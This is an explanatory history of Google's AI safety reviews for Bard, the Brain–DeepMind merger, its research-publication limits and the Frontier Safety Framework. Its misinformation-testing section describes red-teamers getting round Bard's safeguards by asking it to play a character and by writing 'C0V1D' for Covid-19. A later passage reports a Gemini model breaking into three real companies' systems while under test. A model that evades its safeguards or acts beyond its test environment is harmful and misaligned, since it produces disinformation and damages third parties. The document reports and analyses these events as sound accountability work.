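Google also asked employees to test Bard shortly before the March launch. In screenshots that Bloomberg obtained, one employee called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One person wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

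These comments show that Bard had serious faults, but they don't show how common those faults were. People are more likely to post a frightening answer than an ordinary one, and not everyone who opened the February message agreed with it.

Gennai's team had already written down several dangers of chatbots, including false information, emotional attachment and mass harassment online. In March two of its reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They thought Bard wasn't ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch.

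Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled them. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that she had taken the recommendation out of the document and played down how severe the risks were.

Gennai disputed this account. She told The New York Times that she had corrected wrong assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms", and that reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

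Most of this is compatible with what her critics said. She could have added risks to the list and still removed the recommendation, and her remark about experiments sounds more like a reason for removing it than a denial that she did. The main disagreement is over whether she made the risks look less severe. Settling that would require both versions of the document, which neither news organisation published.

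Sending the decision to senior leaders was normal for a product as important as Bard. It was stranger to send them an assessment without the reviewers' conclusion, since Google had said publicly that its reviews could end in a refusal. Calling Bard an "experiment" lowered the public's expectations and, by Gennai's account, also meant that the people who knew most about its risks had no say on whether to launch it. The leaders may still have heard about the reviewers' recommendation in some other way.

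Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted the public to have new technology early so that feedback would improve it. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had wanted to release Meena, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Google told The New York Times that it had made Bard a limited experiment because of its internal debates, so the reviewers may have influenced how Google launched Bard even though they couldn't stop the launch.

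Most of the critics were anonymous, and the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. But Gennai's replies confirm that her team had raised concerns, that she changed their evaluation and that senior leaders then approved the launch.

Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had a similar experience. They warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in Bing in February 2023 and laid off the rest of one of its main ethics teams in mid-March, though it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. One Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. Competition can explain why both companies acted this way, while Google's internal politics could explain only Google's behavior.

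### Did the warnings come true?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was one of several groups outside Google that tested Bard in 2023. It gave Bard 100 simple requests to write about false stories already on the internet (The Star, *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories*, 2023). Asked about the "great reset", a conspiracy theory about a plot to reduce the world's population, Bard wrote 13 paragraphs and said that vaccines contained microchips, 9to5Google reported. NewsGuard repeated the test in August with a random sample of 100 false stories from its database. Brewster and Sadeghi (2023) published the results in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*.

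For *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023), campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to get around Bard's safeguards. They tested 100 false or hateful claims, spending up to 15 minutes on each. Bard usually refused or disagreed when asked a simple question, but it often went along with the claim when asked to play a character. Writing "C0V1D" instead of "Covid-19" also helped them get around the safeguards.

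For the academic study *Stochastic lies*, researchers asked Bard and two other chatbots 28 questions linked to Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. They put each question to each chatbot four times in October 2023 and compared the replies with answers from three experts.

| Test | What it measured | Bard | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, spring 2023 | False stories written, out of 100 | 76 | GPT-4: 100; GPT-3.5: about 80 |
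| Center for Countering Digital Hate, April 2023 | False claims supported without a disclaimer, out of 100 | 78 | Not tested |
| NewsGuard, August 2023 | False stories written, out of 100 | 80 | GPT-4: 98 |
| *Stochastic lies*, October 2023 | Answers that fully agreed with the experts | 73% | Perplexity: 64%; Bing Chat: 56% |

The tests with 100 claims show how easily someone could use Bard to produce propaganda, but not how often it misled people who asked ordinary questions. The campaigners got false text with a disclaimer on another 18 claims, leaving only four on which Bard produced no false text. Its safeguards worked better on some subjects than others. It produced false text without a disclaimer for all ten claims about climate change and 19 of 20 conspiracy theories, but for only five of the ten claims about vaccines.

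Bard failed on four more stories in NewsGuard's second test than in its first, but with only 100 stories in each test, the difference could easily be chance. Google had moved Bard to the more capable PaLM 2 between the tests, and this doesn't seem to have made it better at refusing to write false stories.

Bard did better with questions about Ukraine, although it treated the false claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas as open to reasonable debate. Bing Chat and Perplexity firmly rejected the claim. All three chatbots could give different answers when the researchers repeated a question, so one user might get a true answer and another a false one.

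Bard also behaved less alarmingly than Microsoft's chatbot, which had compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Another AP reporter had a long conversation with Bard in March and saw nothing similar, according to Fortune (2023). That was only one conversation, and Google had been able to learn from Microsoft's trouble before opening Bard to the public. Still, along with the test results, the conversation gives some support to the employees who thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

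The two reviewers were also right that Bard could produce false and dangerous statements. Even if Bard was safer than other chatbots, it might not have been safe enough to release.

These tests and news reports from 2023 show that Bard gave wrong answers and could easily be misused to write text that deceives people, but not that it caused serious harm. They don't document a plane crash, a diving accident or any other injury caused by its advice. Google was embarrassed, but the telescope error had already caused embarrassment before the public could use Bard. Harm from a chatbot is hard to trace, though, because conversations are private and a person who believes a false claim about vaccines may never connect it with a later illness.

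### How Ireland delayed Bard in Europe

Unlike Google's reviewers, who could only advise, regulators in the European Union could enforce the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees how Google handles personal data across the EU. In May 2023, Google told the commission that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June.

In the week of the planned launch, the commission said it had received no detailed briefing and seen no supporting documents. Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said Bard "will not now launch this week", RTÉ reported. The commission sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch.

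Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, about a month late. By then Google had made changes, such as telling users more about what happened to their data and letting them opt out of some uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). It also agreed to review Bard and report to the commission after three months, The Irish Times (2023) reported.

The delay shows that Google could improve Bard within weeks when someone outside the company had the power to insist. It doesn't show that Google's own reviewers were right about false or dangerous answers, because the commission was concerned with privacy.

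Bard's waiting list opened to people in Britain in March. On 15 June, 12 weeks after the launch, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), asked Google for copies of any data protection assessments it had made for Bard or PaLM 2. Google may well have done them already, since privacy reviews were compulsory inside the company. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models* reports that Ireland later opened a formal inquiry into whether Google had protected people's data properly when it developed PaLM 2.

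### Which parts of the old review survived?

Google kept its AI Principles and its compulsory privacy reviews through 2023, and senior executives continued to oversee difficult cases. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company did more than 500 AI Principles reviews that year, over twice as many as before, and that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Dave reported in January 2024 that most teams still didn't have to seek an AI Principles review, so generative AI was probably an exception.

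The increase in reviews didn't necessarily mean that reviewers had more influence, since Google didn't report how many products they had rejected or how often executives had gone ahead against their advice. For a team of about 30, 500 reviews a year is about 17 per person.

The reviews did change Bard in at least one way. Google looked for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human, and limited Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human. In March 2023 Bard told the AP reporter, "I would say that I am on par with ChatGPT", so either Google added the limit later or the limit wasn't very strict.

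Gennai left her post in January 2024, and Google moved 90% of her staff to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of its services. A spokesman said this would strengthen their work, but some of Dave's sources said nobody had told them how the reviews would continue. A separate council at Google DeepMind already handled ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models, including Gemini. By February 2025, Google (2025) was describing a system of requirements and leadership reviews before launch, with monitoring afterwards.

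In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Google moved Gennai's team into the compliance office of its global affairs division. Some members worried about their independence and feared they would end up protecting the company more than its users. Employees raised a similar concern in August 2026, when Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying. They feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

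## Why did Google merge Brain with DeepMind, and how did release practice change afterwards?

Pichai announced on 20 April 2023 that DeepMind and Google Brain would merge to form Google DeepMind. Bard had been open to the public for a month, and Bloomberg had published its investigation of Google's safety reviews the day before the announcement.

### The case for one large model

Pichai merged Brain with DeepMind mainly to speed up Google's work on AI. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Pichai also wrote that the new unit would build AI more safely, but he didn't explain how a merger would help. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his own staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions.

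Jeff Dean's argument for the merger was more practical. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a transcript of a 2026 conversation between four of the people who led the work on Gemini, he describes a half-page memo he wrote before the merger. Dean was helping steer PaLM and its successor at Google, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. Dean wrote that it was silly to divide the company's efforts and computing power this way. The best ideas were spread across teams that weren't really working together, and neither side had all the AI chips.

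Brain's way of sharing out chips made the problem worse. Noam Shazeer told Patel that everyone at Brain got one credit of computing time, a kind of basic income, and that people could pool their credits. This suits a laboratory with many small experiments, but it makes one enormous training run hard to arrange, because someone has to persuade hundreds of colleagues to give up their own projects.

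A rough calculation shows how large the run might have been. The Decoder's *Gemini*, citing The Information, reported in spring 2023 that the planned model would have a trillion parameters and that Google would train it on tens of thousands of its own chips. Google never confirmed the size. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would need 20 trillion tokens:

computing ≈ 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

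That is about 200 times what Chinchilla needed. The 4,096 chips that trained Gopher in 38 days would have taken about 25 years. Even with ten times as many chips, Google would have needed faster ones or a design that used less compute. Dean wanted a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so would have needed considerably less compute. But the calculation helps explain why Google didn't want to pay for two such models at once.

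Work on Gemini had already started when Pichai announced the merger. Vinyals says it began in early 2023, and Hassabis told staff in April that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, had been coordinating for months. Dean chose the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", with the two laboratories in mind. Ynetnews reported that the laboratories had put aside years of hostility, mostly over ethical oversight, because a rival to GPT-4 would need so much computing power. Hassabis later told the newsletter Big Technology that the merger happened partly because projects like Gemini needed so many people and chips.

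The duplication that Google had accepted for years had some advantages. Brain's researchers helped invent the Transformer while DeepMind was concentrating on games, so a single laboratory under Hassabis in 2017 might have missed it. Shazeer told Patel that the new arrangement, in which leaders hand out chips from the top, gave every group a reason to report that its work was going well and ask for more, and less reason to admit that an idea had failed. He still thought the change was good overall, because fewer groups were building the same thing.

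### Who took over whom?

Gizmodo thought Hassabis would become the "grand poobah" of all Google's AI work. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested instead that the merger might end DeepMind as an independent unit.

The appointments support Gizmodo's account. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory, and his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of a new board overseeing its research. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had explained Google's caution to the Associated Press before ChatGPT's release, now reported to Kavukcuoglu. Pichai described Dean's new job as Google's chief scientist as an "elevated role". But two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love (2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*) that Dean was leaving management and would no longer run large teams. He would report to Pichai and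 lead the most important technical projects, starting with the models that became Gemini.

Alphabet had listed DeepMind among its "Other Bets", a group of businesses it didn't expect to matter much to its main business soon. In February 2023 it said it would move DeepMind into its corporate costs, because other parts of Alphabet were using DeepMind's technology. DeepMind had spent years asking for more independence, but after the merger it had a product executive, Eli Collins, among its leaders and an explicit duty to supply Google's products.

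Hassabis also didn't control Bard after the merger, because Pichai left its team in the division that ran search and advertising. In October 2024 Pichai moved the team to DeepMind, by which time Bard had been renamed Gemini. The Information called the move a belated correction of a mistake that had made it harder for Google to compete with OpenAI.

| Period | In charge of the main language models | In charge of the chatbot |
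|---|---|---|
| Before April 2023 | Hassabis at DeepMind, Dean at Google | Google's search and advertising division |
| April 2023 to October 2024 | Hassabis | Google's search and advertising division |
| October 2024 to August 2026 | Hassabis | Hassabis |
| From August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai |

For its first 18 months, Google DeepMind built the models while other managers ran the product in which most people used them. After October 2024, Hassabis had far more influence over what Google released than he'd had in 2021, when DeepMind had no consumer product. But he had also taken on the schedule of a company competing with OpenAI, and his laboratory had lost much of its freedom to work on other things.

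Some staff disliked the bargain. A former DeepMind research engineer told Sifted, a news site about European startups, in 2023 that general AI might become the most profitable product ever and that Google could no longer be sure of building it first. The AI writer Louis Bouchard describes a painful clash between London's academic culture and the "shipping culture" of Mountain View. He counts at least eleven senior AI and cloud executives who left for competitors in 2024 and 2025, and about two dozen DeepMind researchers whom Microsoft hired. He also thinks none of Google's later models would have been possible without the merger. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows what two separate laboratories would have built with the extra money Google was now spending.

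Hassabis described the change more cheerfully in April 2026, when he said on a podcast that the laboratory had gone back to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. DeepMind was a startup from 2010 to 2014, but it put off the question of what it would sell.

### Gemini reaches the public

Google announced Gemini 1.0, a language model that DeepMind's researchers had helped build, in three sizes on 6 December 2023. It made the middle size, Pro, available to the public in Bard the same day and put the smallest, Nano, onto one of its phones.

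Google held back the largest version, Ultra, for about two months. It said it was finishing safety checks, including attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave, and would let selected customers and developers try it first. In February 2024 it renamed Bard as Gemini and opened Ultra to paying subscribers. DeepMind had never released its own language models in stages like this. Ultra's launch shows that a small test with outsiders was practical once managers had a launch date to work towards.

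Google was less careful with its marketing. For one video, it gave Gemini still images and written prompts, but the video appeared to show the model chatting aloud about drawings and objects as a person held them in front of a camera. As with Bard's telescope mistake, Google was embarrassed by an advertisement it could have checked.

Google's headline test score for Ultra was 90.0% on MMLU, the exam on which Gopher had scored 60.0%. This passed the 89.8% estimate for human experts, but Google got it by having the model work through each question 32 times and combining the answers when enough of them agreed. With the simpler method that most laboratories used, Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%.

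The Gemini technical report, from December 2023, contains much less about how the model works than the Gopher and Chinchilla papers did. Google's researchers gave the sizes of the two Nano models, 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, but not those of Pro or Ultra. They said they had chosen the amount of training text using the Chinchilla method, which DeepMind had published in 2022, but they didn't disclose the amount.

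Google kept reorganising to work faster. The Information reported that by autumn 2023, lawyers could review a new Bard feature within a day, and the team could do in a week what had once taken three months. In April 2024, Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* that he was further consolidating the teams that built models.

### Why DeepMind published less

The limits on publishing began before the merger. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Dean had told Google's researchers in February, the month Google announced Bard, to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Dean then ran Brain but had no authority over DeepMind.

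Dean described a milder version of this policy to Patel. He said Google publishes some work openly, puts some techniques into products before publishing them, and may not publish things it considers "super critical". His example of a technique that went into a product first was a way of taking photographs in the dark, which Google put in its Pixel phones before its researchers wrote it up. Shazeer said Google was publishing "a little less" than it used to.

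Seven current and former DeepMind scientists, interviewed by the Financial Times for an April 2025 article, described stricter limits on publishing. They said the company had added more checks and paperwork to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), another summary of the article, mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

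Google blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists papers with sensitive information about Gemini and papers in which Gemini did badly against competitors. DeepMind also stopped some work on the weaknesses of other companies' systems because it didn't want to look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

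A current DeepMind researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing a paper like the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Someone who had left DeepMind said that being unable to publish ends a researcher's career. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

All of these summaries rest on one investigation. Scientists who feel that a company has blocked their careers may also judge it unfairly. Still, seven people is a fair number for a story like this, DeepMind didn't deny the main point, and Dean and Shazeer had already said much the same in public.

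Safety could justify part of the policy. Hassabis had told TIME before the merger that he worried about states and companies using published research irresponsibly, and a paper on another chatbot's weaknesses might help people attack it. But security researchers usually deal with that risk by telling the developer first and publishing once the fault is fixed. Safety doesn't justify hiding a result that makes Gemini look bad. DeepMind had publicly reported Gopher's and Sparrow's faults when it had no chatbot customers to put off.

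### Safety rules and late reports

While it was publishing less about its methods, Google DeepMind was writing more about how it would handle dangerous models. It introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework works in three steps:

1. Researchers define "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if nobody took extra precautions. The first version covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research itself.
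2. They test models regularly for signs that one is getting close to a level. The original aim was to test whenever the computing behind a model had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training.
3. If a model sets off one of these warnings, the company makes a plan, which can include guarding the weights more closely against theft and limiting who can use the model.

This framework is more specific than anything DeepMind had in 2021. Weidinger and colleagues had listed 21 risks without saying how safe a model had to be, while the framework at least links a test result to a response. It covers different dangers, though, so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or repeats stereotypes could pass every test in it. Google also wrote the levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own response is good enough.

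A year later, Google was late to publish the results of such tests. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", at the end of March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune reported that Google had not published a safety report for the model, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published one about three weeks after the launch, and an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was "meager" and "worrisome". In August, Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay.

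Google may have run all the tests and been slow to write the missing document. For three weeks, though, outsiders had to trust that it had run them, while people were already using the model. In 2021, by contrast, DeepMind published a detailed summary of Gopher's faults but outsiders could not use the model. Google had also called Bard an experiment at its launch in 2023.

#### The tests that reached real companies

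In September 2026, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that a Gemini model had got into real companies' systems that year while Google was testing it. Google confirmed this.

Sparrow could search the web but couldn't break into a computer, so DeepMind could protect the public from it by keeping it in the laboratory. That offers less protection when a model can write and run its own attacks and its test environment has a way out to the internet. Google had begun to allow for this general kind of risk in September 2025, when it extended some of the reviews in its safety framework from public launches to large-scale internal use of certain models. A test is not quite the same as large-scale internal use, and one affected three companies that hadn't signed up for any Google product.

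The incident also suggests a drawback to Hassabis's wish that AI had stayed "in the lab for longer". With more time, scientists might have understood their models better, but labs would also have done more testing of powerful systems that the public didn't know existed.

### How complete was the reversal?

In 2022 DeepMind published a way to train better language models, which competitors could use, but it didn't let anyone use the model it had trained that way. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people could use DeepMind's models, but its researchers needed several approvals before they could explain how the models worked. There were exceptions both before and after this change.

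Before the merger, DeepMind withheld the weights and training text of its language models, but it did release one major system, AlphaFold, in 2021.

Gemma is the clearest exception after the merger. Google launched this family of small language models in February 2024 and let anyone download the weights, which DeepMind had never done with a language model of Gopher's kind. By August 2026 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times, Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he wrote with Hassabis. This doesn't count users, since one developer may download a model many times. The first Gemma models had about 2 and 7 billion parameters, which fits the pattern Solaiman found for 2018 to 2022, when companies were more open with small models.

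AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, falls in between. In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, published a detailed paper in *Nature* and opened a free website for non-commercial research, but withheld the code. Many scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on the work, and in November DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web in 2025 that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold 3 suggests she was partly right, because this time DeepMind had a drug business to protect and scientists had to push for access.

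| System | Could outsiders use it at launch? | What Google or DeepMind published about the method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | Yes | Detailed paper and code | Yes |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | No | Detailed paper, including size and amount of text | No |
| Gemini 1.0, 2023 | Yes, except Ultra | Outline, without the size of Pro or Ultra | No |
| Gemma, 2024 | Yes | Report with size and amount of text | Yes |
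| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Yes, on a website with limits | Detailed paper, code six months later | Later, for academics |

So the reversal is much stronger for the largest language models, where Google competes directly with OpenAI, than elsewhere. As Dean told Patel, DeepMind's researchers still present many papers at conferences such as NeurIPS.

DeepMind became secretive about its methods when it got a product to sell, which suggests a commercial motive. If its main worry had been the spread of dangerous knowledge, it would have had more reason to keep the Chinchilla method secret than to hide a comparison in which Gemini came second. The people who built the models also came to value releasing them as a way to learn. Kavukcuoglu said in the 2026 conversation that you don't want to build intelligence "in a black box", and that the team had to have something people were using to learn what they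 needed. OpenAI had given a similar reason for launching ChatGPT.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Nobody replaced him as chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president, responsible for the Gemini models, the Gemini app and advanced research.

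Hassabis told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" because he felt that general AI was close. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis already spent much of his time on work outside the company. Dean announced the same day that he was leaving with Vinyals and two other senior researchers to start a company. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), he said that outside a public company they could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest, and a Google spokesperson said that his departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

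Google had some poor results, though it didn't give them as a reason. In May it had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but the model was still in testing in August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had paid too little attention to coding, which had become one of the main uses of AI. One said that in summer 2025 Google had been preoccupied with beating OpenAI at chat and protecting its search traffic. If that is right, the search business was still influencing what Google's AI researchers worked on, though by then it was a reason to improve the chatbot rather than to withhold it. None of the engineers attributed the delay to safety.

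The new arrangement made official a change that was already under way. An engineer told Nolan that Google had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. Hassabis himself wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

Many employees saw the change as Google absorbing DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and has a lower title than Hassabis had, and several of the best-known researchers in London had recently left. "A lot of people are quite upset by it," one engineer told Nolan. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) also describes power shifting from London to California. But Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, since before Google bought it, and those who lost authority over Gemini in these years included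 Dean, Google's own most famous engineer.

Google denied that power was moving to California. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". That promise doesn't cover releases, since Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai for both the models and the app, and Hassabis can advise but no longer runs either.

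DeepMind still has a formal role in safety decisions. In the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google named two DeepMind councils and one Google council among the bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous model. But Google hasn't said publicly whose decision would stand if one of those councils wanted to stop a launch and Pichai wanted to go ahead.
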